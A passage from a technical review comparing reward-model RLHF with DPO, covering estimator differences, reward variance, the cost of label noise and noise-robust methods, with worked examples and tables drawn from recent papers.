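| Many labels are wrong | Classifier or Bradley–Terry loss | The advantage passes from the classifier to Bradley–Terry at about 10% wrong labels. |
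| Preferences form a cycle | Which pairs judges compare | The fit becomes more confidently wrong. If each majority in the cycle were 95%, it would predict that 91% prefer A to C, when only 5% do. |
| Labels include degrees | Ordinal or binary loss | The difference grows, because plain votes reveal less about large gaps. |

With a KL penalty, the sizes of the reward gaps matter too. Retuning $\beta$ can compensate for a reward model that shrinks every gap by the same factor, but it cannot fully compensate for the classifier, which shrinks some gaps more than others.

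## Does it matter whether a reward model is used at all?

In theory, using a reward model need not matter. If the reward model and the policy can express the same preferences, the two-stage method and DPO reach the same policy from the same preference data. Real training differs from this ideal in several ways, most of which favour using a reward model.

### Why the two methods can agree

The derivation of DPO showed that every reward function has a best KL-penalised policy and that every policy implies a reward. Suppose the reward model can represent all the rewards that the available policies imply, and no others. Maximum likelihood then picks the same reward whether we search through rewards or policies, because both searches rank candidates by how well they predict the votes. The second stage of RLHF only converts that reward into its best policy.

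*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any number of comparisons and any coverage, provided that the optimisation is exact and the best policy is available. The paper adds that a reward model fitted to votes cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the votes do. Sampling new responses and scoring them with that model adds no votes.

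Similar algebra shows that many direct methods are the same method under different names. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) reduces the losses of 33 methods to a standard form where possible. Ten share one form, including DPO and two methods derived from game theory, SPPO and Nash-MD. IPO has a different form. GRPO has none, because the weight it gives a pair of responses depends on the other responses in the batch. PPO is outside the scheme because it weights single responses instead of pairs. Methods with the same form can still produce different policies, because the form doesn't specify which responses they train on.

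### When the policy cannot express the reward

A language model has far fewer parameters than possible responses, so its policies can imply only some rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the true reward is not among them, DPO selects the one that best predicts the votes, giving more weight to pairs that judges compare often. A reward model that cannot represent the true reward has the same weakness, as the cycle example showed, but a reward model can sometimes represent the true reward when no available policy implies it.

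In their example, a prompt has three responses with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1. Changing $\theta$ can make either the best or the middle response more likely than the worst, but not both. The policy starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three responses are equally likely and the average reward is 1.

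Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the middling response and the bad one, and set $\beta = 1$. Judges prefer the middling response 73% of the time, and DPO matches this by setting $\theta = 1$. Given unlimited data, the two-stage method instead learns all three rewards and then looks for the policy with the highest penalised reward.

| Method | Best response | Middling response | Bad response | Average true reward |
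|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO | 9% | 67% | 24% | 0.85 |
| Two-stage | 66% | 9% | 25% | 1.42 |

In this example, DPO makes the policy worse than it was before training, even with unlimited votes that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The reference model gives each response a third of the time, so poor coverage doesn't explain the failure either. If most comparisons were between the best response and the middling one, DPO would set $\theta = -0.5$ and give the best response 51% of the time.

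If we make the preferences clearer by tripling all the rewards, 95% of judges prefer the best response to the middling one, but DPO now gives the best response only 0.2% of the time. Luo and colleagues' inequality still holds, because the reward implied by DPO's policy has a large estimation error. But the example shows that this error can depend on the method and can grow as preferences become clearer.

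Failures like this may also be harder to notice under DPO. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that DPO trains the policy to prefer the chosen response more strongly than the reference model does. The loss can therefore improve while the policy still favours the rejected response. A policy trained in two stages can also favour the rejected response, but developers can then check separately whether the reward model is wrong or the KL penalty is too strong.

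Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, is still a direct method, but it adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each training response. A penalty keeps these numbers close to changes that would not alter the best KL-penalised policy, so they can account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Accuracy rose from 25% to 27% with DPO and to 39% with AuxDPO. The added numbers might also reduce the influence of unusual labels, which may explain part of the gain.

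### Which method wins when a class is too small?

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) work through the possible cases, assuming unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation. They judge each method by the true reward its policy earns minus the KL penalty. In the table, "best policy" means the policy that scores highest on this measure.

| What the available functions include | Result |
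|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | The two methods tie. |
| The true reward but not the best policy | The two-stage method does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. Online DPO cannot always catch up. |
| The best policy but not the true reward | DPO does at least as well as the two-stage method and sometimes better. |
| Neither, and the reward model can express the same rewards as the policy | The two methods tie, but online DPO can beat both. |
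| Neither, and one can express more rewards than the other | Either method can win. |

The last row means that a more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy. When every reward function the model can represent is wrong, training selects the one that fits the comparisons best. A more flexible model may be able to represent another wrong reward function that fits the comparisons better but leads to a worse policy.

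*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about inadequate reward models. If the closest available reward is off by up to $\epsilon$, its bound for the two-stage method includes an extra $2\epsilon$ that remains however much data there is. DPO can avoid this term if the best policy is available and $\beta$ shrinks as the dataset grows.

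Shi and colleagues expect the case in the second row to be more common than the case in the third, because a good policy is usually more complicated than the reward it maximises. However, developers often use a smaller network for the reward model than for the policy. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion.

### What changes with limited data?

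Nika and colleagues also compare the methods when both classes contain the truth but comparisons are limited. The reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features, and the logarithm of the policy's probability is, up to a constant for each prompt, a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. After $n$ comparisons, the gap between the learned policy and the best one is of order

$$\text{two-stage: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

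These expressions leave out constants, logarithms, coverage and the reward given up because of the KL penalty.

Suppose the reward depends on 100 features and the policy on 10,000, with 100,000 comparisons and $\beta = 0.1$. The two-stage bound is about 0.03. DPO's bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Raising $\beta$ to 0.32, the best value for DPO's bound, lowers that bound to 0.32, but the stronger penalty also keeps the policy closer to the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's bound falls below the two-stage bound only after 100 million comparisons.

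Nika and colleagues conclude that when the reward and the policy have the same dimension, DPO does better with large samples because $1/n$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, but this is doubtful. If the reward and the policy use the same features, the rewards implied by the policies are exactly those the reward model can represent. Apart from any limits on the size of the weights, DPO and the two-stage method then return the same policy from the same data, so the different rates must come from the proofs. Zhao and colleagues' inequality gives the two-stage method a $1/(\beta n)$ rate too, if coverage is good. The difference in dimension therefore matters more than the difference in rate.

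Even when the reward model and the policy have the same dimension, using a reward model can require less data if the true reward depends on only a few features. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-word responses, in which only $k$ of $d$ features of the first word affect its reward. A reward model has to find only those $k$ features, but a policy also has to account for which second words are likely to follow, and this can involve all $d$ features. With $k = 10$ and $d = 10{,}000$, reward learning needs on the order of $k\log d \approx 92$ comparisons, compared with 10,000 for DPO.

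This advantage depends on the estimator as well as the reward model, because the fitting method must favour rewards with few features. The proof also assumes that the weights for the second word are already known. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small language model with 774 million parameters. As they cut the training set from 9,000 comparisons to 1,000, an ordinary reward model increasingly outperformed the reward implied by DPO.

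### Is judging a response easier than writing one?

Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online training on summarizing Reddit posts, using the same preference data and starting model for both. To rule out differences between PPO and DPO, they used the DPO loss throughout. For the offline version, they trained directly on the human comparisons. For the online version, they drew 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst.

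Online DPO first trained a reward model on the same human votes that offline DPO used directly, and its summaries won more often with GPT-4o as the judge. Online DPO also improved policies that had already been through offline DPO. Its advantage was about 10 to 12 points of win rate across the dataset sizes tested.

They then tested several possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
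|---|---|---|
| The online version trains for longer | Give offline DPO a second pass through the data | Online DPO still did better. |
| The KL penalty works better online | Use the same penalty for both versions | The gap remained. |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly triple the number of prompts used online | The win rate barely changed. |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Train both only on responses from the initial model | Online training still improved the offline DPO policy. |

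Their preferred explanation is that judging a response is simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, we can check a route by seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one, we need to know which way to turn at every junction. Similarly, a policy has to account for all the possible continuations when it chooses each word, while a reward model scores the finished response. If simple rewards are easier to learn, fitting one first narrows the search to policies that are best for some simple reward.

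This predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. The online version gained at most about one point with two-word summaries, and nothing when summaries were scored by how closely their wording matched a human-written reference. In the original task, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging them is fairly simple.

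The result of the reference-matching test could also be explained by an inaccurate reward model, since the model had to predict the match without seeing the reference summary. The paper's theory also predicts that the advantage disappears with enough human data, but the largest dataset in its experiments was too small to show this.

### Does DPO fail because it has to learn to write?

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge one version of this explanation. The reward implied by a DPO policy often ranks responses less accurately than an ordinary reward model does. They prove that this isn't because DPO has to learn to write good responses in order to recognise them. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy can give every correct answer an implied reward at least 1 higher than every incorrect one while making correct answers, in total,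 no more than 22,000 times as likely as before. If the reference model answers correctly once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy may succeed only once in 45 million.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The reward implied by DPO distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but the DPO policy never produced a correct route.

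Razin and colleagues instead attribute DPO's weaker ranking to its dependence on the exact words in the training data. An ordinary reward model scores an internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. DPO changes the probabilities of particular words, so raising the probability that a response opens with "Yes" lowers the probability of other openings, even ones with a similar meaning such as "Absolutely".

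One experiment trained ordinary reward models and models with implied rewards to prefer responses that agreed with a statement. Both ranked the original wordings perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, the ordinary reward models were still right every time, but the implied rewards were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than chance. In more realistic tests on six language models, ordinary reward models were usually better at ranking paraphrased or translated responses, but they had no such advantage when the subject changed from general conversation to mathematics or code.

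These results do not rule out Swamy and colleagues' explanation, which concerns how many comparisons it takes to learn a good policy. The Hamiltonian experiment measures only how well a policy ranks responses. But the policy's dependence on exact words could also explain why reward models helped so little with two-word summaries, which can be reworded in fewer ways. Both teams found that an ordinary reward model usually ranks familiar kinds of responses better than a policy does, but they disagree about the cause.

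### An accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Better ranking does not always mean better training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the important quantity is reward variance, which measures how much the reward model's scores vary across the policy's own responses:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]$$

If the policy's responses all get nearly the same score, algorithms such as PPO improve the policy slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power $-1/3$, whether the reward being raised is the true one or the fitted one.

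In the sky example, the policy gives A 20% of the time, so a fitted gap of 1 produces a reward variance of 0.16. A fitted gap of 0.01 ranks the answers just as well but cuts the variance 10,000-fold. The general lower bound on training time grows about 22-fold. If the policy has a separate parameter for each answer and there is no KL penalty, the actual training time grows 100-fold.

Multiplying all the rewards by 100 would fix this example, but rescaling does not always help. Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 1, B a score of 0.99 and gibberish a score of −1. It ranks all three correctly, and its scores cover a wide range. But if the policy only ever writes A or B, and never gibberish, its rewards differ by only 0.01.

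To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models. They treated a larger reward model as the true reward and put all the reward models on a common scale. The table shows four of the seven rewards they compared. Accuracy is the share of pairs each reward ranked in the same order as the true reward.

| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
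|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the policy's own responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Model trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with the gaps reduced | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The version with reduced gaps ranked every pair correctly but raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, using one of the imperfect models worked better than using the true reward. Across the six rewards other than the true reward, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

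The negative correlations do not mean that accuracy is harmful, because with only six rewards, the deliberately altered one has a large influence on them. With inaccurate reward models, the true reward also levelled off sooner and could then start to fall. In a second experiment, which used publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance was inaccurate. Training with it produced the largest increase in its own score, but not the largest increase in the true reward.

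Accuracy is enough for some uses, such as Best-of-N, where no reward model can beat one that ranks the responses perfectly. Sun and colleagues tested their estimators with Best-of-N, and the regret in Luo and colleagues' paper also depends only on which response is ranked first. A reward model can therefore score well on these measures even if a policy would learn from it very slowly.

Clear preferences can also help by increasing reward variance. If people strongly prefer some of the policy's responses to others, an accurate reward model will score those responses very differently, and the policy will learn faster. But clear preferences between excellent and terrible responses don't help in this way if the policy never writes the terrible ones. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model for one language model was not always the best for another. We therefore can't fully judge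 a dataset or an estimator without knowing which policy it will be used to train.

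## What does label noise cost, and can a better estimator recover it?

Random mistakes in the labels mostly increase the amount of data needed. If a random 20% of labels are wrong, a reward model needs about three times as many comparisons to learn which of two similar responses people prefer. A better estimator can correct the bias that such mistakes cause and use the data more efficiently, but it works less well when the mistakes follow a pattern.

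### A ceiling for every estimator

Even perfect labels support only a limited improvement. Aouad and colleagues derive the ceiling mentioned earlier from a simple model with a large stock of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation $s$. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. Judges compare $M$ pairs, which the researchers choose without knowing the rewards or the prompts to come. The policy then picks a relevant response. The reference model picks without regard to reward, so its responses are average. If the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $K$, then

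$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\le\; s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit that $K$ places on the gain follows from an inequality in information theory. For any $t > 0$, $t$ times the gain is at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^{t \times (\text{reward} - \text{mean})}$ over the reference model's responses. For normally distributed rewards that logarithm is $t^2s^2/2$, so the gain is at most $K/t + ts^2/2$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/s$, where it equals $s\sqrt{2K}$. Roughly, a divergence of $K$ lets the policy pick the best of $e^K$ responses from the reference model.

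The limit from $M$ comes from counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so the policy can expect only an average reward from those. At best it picks the top response among the $2pM$ that judges have seen, and the highest of that many normal draws is on average at most about $s\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above the mean. (The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of falling back on an average response.)

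Suppose every comparison is relevant to every prompt, so $p = 1$, and $K$ is large enough not to matter. With 600 comparisons the ceiling is about $3.8s$, and with 300,000 it is about $5.2s$, so 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only 37%.

Labels only help a policy find the best response that judges have seen, and noisy labels help less, so label noise lowers the gain the policy achieves. Noise doesn't change the ceiling on that gain, because the counting argument starts from the assumption that the policy can find that response.

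Aouad and colleagues show what is achievable by comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses once, which means 774 responses for 300,000 comparisons. If the labels are clean, these comparisons give a perfect ranking. If they are noisy, the responses can still be ranked by their share of wins. In both cases the gain is at least a constant times $s\sqrt{\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. With noisy labels, the constant depends on the judges' noise scale relative to $s$.

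They also prove that the reward lost to noise shrinks to zero as $M$ grows, but their bound on this loss is very loose. If the noise scale equals $s$, so that about 28% of labels are wrong, the bound takes about $10^{70}$ comparisons to fall below one standard deviation of reward. The proof allows for very large reward gaps, which produces the same kind of exponential factor that made very clear preferences hard to measure.

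Their experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model as the judge and trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The data contained 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts. For the noisy version, they drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. They then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 responses to new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward it reached.

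The square-root-log curve fitted well with and without noise. For the smallest proxy, $R^2$ was 0.992 without noise and 0.951 with it; for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy, it was 0.989 and 0.963. But $R^2$ measures how closely the results follow the curve, not how high the curve rises, so it would have been just as high if noise had halved every gain. Aouad and colleagues plot the reward levels with and without noise but don't give the difference as a number, so the experiment is better evidence for the scaling law than for how much noise reduces reward.

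We can calculate how much label noise reduces the gain in the simplest case, where a policy chooses between two random responses by a single vote. With clean labels, the average gain is $0.56s$. If Bradley–Terry noise changes 33.6% of the labels, as in the experiment, the gain falls by half, to $0.28s$. Combining many votes recovers part of this loss.

### How the cost grows with the flip rate

The flip rate $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a label is reversed. Flips multiply a winning probability's distance from 1/2 by $1-2\varepsilon$, and for close pairs the information in each label is multiplied by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. The table shows the effect on a dataset of 300,000 comparisons. Its last column is only a rough guide. It treats noise as a reduction in dataset size and then applies the ceiling with $p = 1$.

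| Flip rate | Noisy labels needed to replace one clean label | Equivalent number of clean labels | Ceiling at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300,000 | $5.2s$ |
| 10% | 1.6 | 192,000 | $5.1s$ |
| 20% | 2.8 | 108,000 | $5.0s$ |
| 30% | 6.3 | 48,000 | $4.8s$ |
| 40% | 25 | 12,000 | $4.5s$ |
| 45% | 100 | 3,000 | $4.2s$ |

A flip rate of 20% wastes almost two thirds of the data but lowers the reward ceiling by only 4%, because reward grows slowly with data. The ceiling falls faster as the flip rate approaches 50%, where the labels contain no information.

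Experiments with real language models show a similar pattern. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that adding 10 points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the rate was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise, with win rates above one half, but it made the model worse when the labels were completely random.

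Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, explain why some datasets tolerate more noise than others. In their model, prompts fall into two groups that call for opposite one-word answers. The language model represents each prompt as a direction in a space with $d$ dimensions, and each group clusters around its own average direction. A parameter $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. For $N$ comparisons and a short training run, the share of new prompts on which the policy learns the wrong preference is at most

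$$c\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\Big) \qquad\text{if}\qquad \varepsilon \;\le\; \frac12 - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

where $c$ and $C$ are constants. The flip rate doesn't appear in the bound on the error, only in the condition for it to hold. In 512 dimensions, the exponential is about 0.5 when $\gamma = 1/8$ and about $10^{-15}$ when $\gamma = 1$.

Early in training, the boundary between the two groups depends on the average of the labelled examples. Random flips shorten this average by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, but on average they don't change its direction. Sampling error does change the direction, and has a larger effect when the average is short. A slightly tilted boundary still separates groups that are far apart, but puts many prompts on the wrong side when the groups nearly touch. Keeping the tilt small requires $N$ to grow at least as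 fast as $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2)$, which contains the same factor as the table. As the flip rate approaches 50%, the error rises roughly linearly towards one half.

Im and Li tested this by training Llama models to agree or disagree with statements about an AI system's behaviour. Statements about making "acausal trades" were well separated in the models' representations, while statements about removing safety precautions were less separated. Accuracy stayed high up to a larger flip rate on the acausal-trade statements. The pattern held for DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC.

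Separation depends on the model as well as on how clear the judges' preference is. For the safety statements, the distance between the two groups was 3.3 in a 3-billion-parameter model, 5.1 in an 8-billion-parameter model and 7.2 in an instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model. Tolerance for noise increased in the same order. A better starting model can therefore make the same noisy labels less harmful.

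### Where the errors fall

The harm from label noise depends on which pairs are mislabeled as well as how many. In the single-vote example, Bradley–Terry noise flipped 33.6% of labels and left half of the gain. If the same number of errors had fallen on pairs at random, only a third of the gain, or $0.19s$, would have been left. Bradley–Terry noise does less harm because its errors fall mostly on close pairs, where choosing the wrong response loses little reward.

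*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) similarly distinguishes uniform flips from errors concentrated on close cases, in labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. It treats the concentrated errors as more realistic, since people disagree more about ambiguous cases. Experiments that flip labels uniformly may therefore exaggerate the harm done by a given number of human errors.

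Systematic bias is more dangerous than uniform label flips because errors that depend on a feature such as length can reverse the majority preference for a whole class of pairs. Uniform flips weaken every preference but don't change which response the majority prefers.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares the two cases on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. One experiment flipped labels at random, and another flipped them according to response length so that shorter responses appeared better. Dr. DPO, a version of DPO designed to resist noise, did worse than plain DPO once length-dependent flips reached 20%. This is probably because robust losses give less weight to pairs that contradict what the model has learned, and if the model has learned the bias, those are the correctly labelled pairs.

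*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* found that the three types of noise it tested did similar harm when the noise rate was the same. The length experiment shows that this isn't true of every type, at least for estimators that try to model the noise.

### Correcting the loss

If the flip rate is known, the bias from uniform flips has an exact remedy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, work out the probability of a recorded label, including the chance that it is a flip. Maximum likelihood then gives a new loss for a fitted reward gap $g$ between the recorded winner and loser:

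$$-\log\frac{e^{g}+a}{e^{g}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

When $\varepsilon = 0$, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The same formula works for DPO, with the implied reward gap in place of $g$.

In the sky example, with a flip rate of 20%, the ordinary loss fits a gap of 0.57 instead of 1, even with unlimited data. A policy with $\beta = 0.5$ then gives the short answer 44% of the time instead of 65%. The corrected loss recovers the gap of 1.

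The corrected loss also changes which pairs influence training. At a fitted gap of −5, where the model strongly disagrees with the label, a pair has a weight of 0.99 in the ordinary loss but only 0.02 in the corrected loss with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which in effect treats the label as wrong.

But removing the bias does not restore the lost information. The next table adds a 20% flip rate to the earlier figures for the number of votes needed on one pair, assuming the estimator knows the flip rate exactly.

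| Winning probability | Votes to settle which is better, clean | With 20% flips | Votes to measure the gap to a standard error of 0.1, clean | With 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 380 | 1,060 | 400 | 1,130 |
| 0.73 | 14 | 46 | 510 | 1,660 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 9 | 2,100 | 21,800 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 7 | 10,100 | 464,000 |

When preferences are clear, a few votes still show which response is better, even when some labels are flipped. Measuring how much better it is becomes almost impossible, because most of the rare votes against it are now mistakes. Very clear preferences are already difficult for a KL-penalised policy, and this noise makes them harder.

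The flip rate is also rarely known. Wang and colleagues treat $a$ as a setting to tune and prove that overestimating the noise does no harm, provided the better response would always win without noise. If judges sincerely disagree, an overestimate can do a lot of harm. Suppose the labels in the sky example contain no flips, but the loss assumes a flip rate of 20%. It treats most of the sincere votes for the long answer as mistakes and fits a gap of 2.0 instead of 1, so the policy gives the short answer 94% of the time. If the loss assumes a flip rate of 27% or more, the fitted gap becomes infinite.

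A mistake and a minority preference look identical in a single label, so researchers have to estimate the flip rate from other data, such as repeated judgements or test questions with known answers.

### Do noise-resistant methods work in practice?

In tests from 2024, label noise harmed plain DPO by different amounts. In *ROPO* (2024), a flip rate of 20% lowered DPO's win rate by up to 14.4% and IPO's by 5.0%, while the paper's own method lost at most 2.4%. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), raising the flip rate from 10% to 30% lowered DPO's win rate only from 83.0% to 79.6%. Training length may partly explain the difference, because *ROPO* found that with noisy labels DPO generally did worse after a second or third pass through the data than after the first.

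Simple adjustments to the loss gave little protection against label noise. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that flipping 40% of labels reduced accuracy at predicting preferences from 63.6% to 55.2%. With label smoothing, which trains the model as if every label had a small chance of being wrong, accuracy still fell to 55.3%.

Newer methods change the reward model as well as the loss. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build each reward from non-negative features multiplied by non-negative weights. They treat both as uncertain, and training pushes most of them towards zero. This is meant to stop the reward model from relying on many weak cues, such as length, that happen to match the labels.

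With 40% of the labels flipped, the Bayesian model improved on Bradley–Terry by up to 16.7%, which put it about level with a Bradley–Terry model trained with 10% to 20% flipped. Duan and colleagues also ran a fuller test at 25%. The table gives accuracy on held-out comparisons from the dataset used for training.

| Base model and training comparisons | Bradley–Terry, original labels | Bradley–Terry, 25% flipped | Bayesian, original labels | Bayesian, 25% flipped |
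|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 68.8% | 66.0% | 74.2% | 71.8% |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 72.1% | 69.5% | 77.0% | 74.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | 74.5% | 71.2% | 77.2% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | 76.6% | 74.5% | 78.8% | 77.4% |

In every row, the Bayesian model trained on noisy labels did at least as well as the Bradley–Terry model trained on the original ones, so in that sense a better estimator can make up for noise. But the Bayesian model is mainly a better reward model in general, and most of its advantage was there before the noise was added. Flipping labels lowered accuracy by an average of 2.7 points for Bradley–Terry and 2.3 points for the Bayesian model, so it recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

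More data had a similar effect. With ten times as many comparisons, Bradley–Terry models trained on noisy labels matched or slightly beat those trained on the smaller dataset with its original labels.

Pan and colleagues try to find the bad labels and leave them out. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of items so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. It matches each labelled response with the reward model's predictions for similar responses, and the mismatch is larger if the responses differ in meaning or if the label contradicts the prediction. Ordinary optimal transport has to match everything, but SelectiveRM leaves out the data with the largest mismatch, ideally about 20% of the dataset when 20% of the labels are wrong, and trains on the rest.

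They compared it with ordinary training and 15 other noise-handling methods at a flip rate of 20%. The table shows $R^2$ on clean test labels, where 1 is perfect prediction. ILDE was the strongest of the other methods.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, 20% flips | ILDE, 20% flips | SelectiveRM, 20% flips | SelectiveRM, 5% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
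| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

All the noise-handling methods did better than ordinary training, and the gaps between the best ones were small. SelectiveRM's results at flip rates of 10% and 15% fell between those at 5% and 20%. Pan and colleagues compare it with other methods only at 20%, so its advantage at lower noise levels is unknown. Each label marked a single response as "good" or "bad", so the results may not fully apply to comparisons between responses.

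The benefits were smaller when the reward models were used to train a policy. Safety scores on three tests were 1 to 5 points higher than with ordinary training. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when errors look like a consistent pattern. The method could also discard a correct label on an unusual case, such as a fluent answer that closely resembles many good answers but contains one false sentence.

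### A warning from checkable answers

The strongest evidence against relying on better algorithms comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program compares a model's answer with a reference answer. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on wrong reference answers scored 8 to 10 points lower on mathematics tests than one trained on correct answers. Earlier studies had suggested that training works almost as well with wrong answers, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one widely cited dataset were correct. They removed these before training their model.

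They then made half of the answers wrong and tried five improved versions of GRPO, the standard algorithm for this kind of training. All five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on clean data. None improved on plain GRPO with the same noisy data by more than 2 points across all the tests. One of the five, PGFC, was designed specifically to correct for wrong rewards, and it failed even though Zhu and Kang told it the true noise rate. (The other four were designed to make training more stable or less biased in general, so their failure is less surprising.)

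Natural errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 questions from a dataset for translating English into database queries and corrected 62% of them. Five larger models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original version than on the corrected one. PGFC did not reliably help here either.

These percentages don't translate directly into flip rates for preferences. Preference labels have only two values, so flipping half of them at random leaves no signal for any estimator to recover. But when half of the reference answers are wrong, the other half still reward correct solutions.

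The errors also reach the policy differently. A wrong reference answer penalises the model every time it solves that question correctly. In the mathematics experiments, the wrong answers came from the model being trained, so it could easily reproduce them and earn the reward. Training on wrong answers earned an average reward 149% higher than training on correct ones, and the model explored less. In RLHF, a wrong preference label is one of many examples used to train the reward model, and similar pairs with correct labels can outweigh it before the policy trains on the result.

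The finding therefore applies best to systematic errors in preferences. If judges consistently reward a habit the model already has, such as making confident but unsupported claims, the policy can exploit that error just as the mathematics model exploited its own wrong answers. PGFC and Dr. DPO both failed on errors that depended on the content of the example. The results for reward models are more relevant to scattered mistakes, and they show that extra data or a better estimator can offset moderate noise. Zhu and Kang studied only tasks with definite answers and left open-ended tasks to future work.

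## Which made more difference in controlled experiments, the data or the algorithm?

Switching datasets usually made more difference than switching algorithms, but datasets differ in much more than how clear their preferences are. When researchers kept the same pool of responses and changed only the labels, the change made about as much difference as switching algorithms.

### Fourteen datasets and two algorithms

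Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, separately on 14 preference datasets. They scored each version on 11 benchmarks in six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The model averaged 56.8 before preference training. The lowest average after training was 51.5, with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots. The highest was 61.0, with UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4.

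They also trained with PPO on five of the datasets, using the same labelled pairs and cutting the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs. The last column of the table shows the difference recalculated from the five categories other than safety.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Difference | Difference without safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 | −0.9 |
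| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
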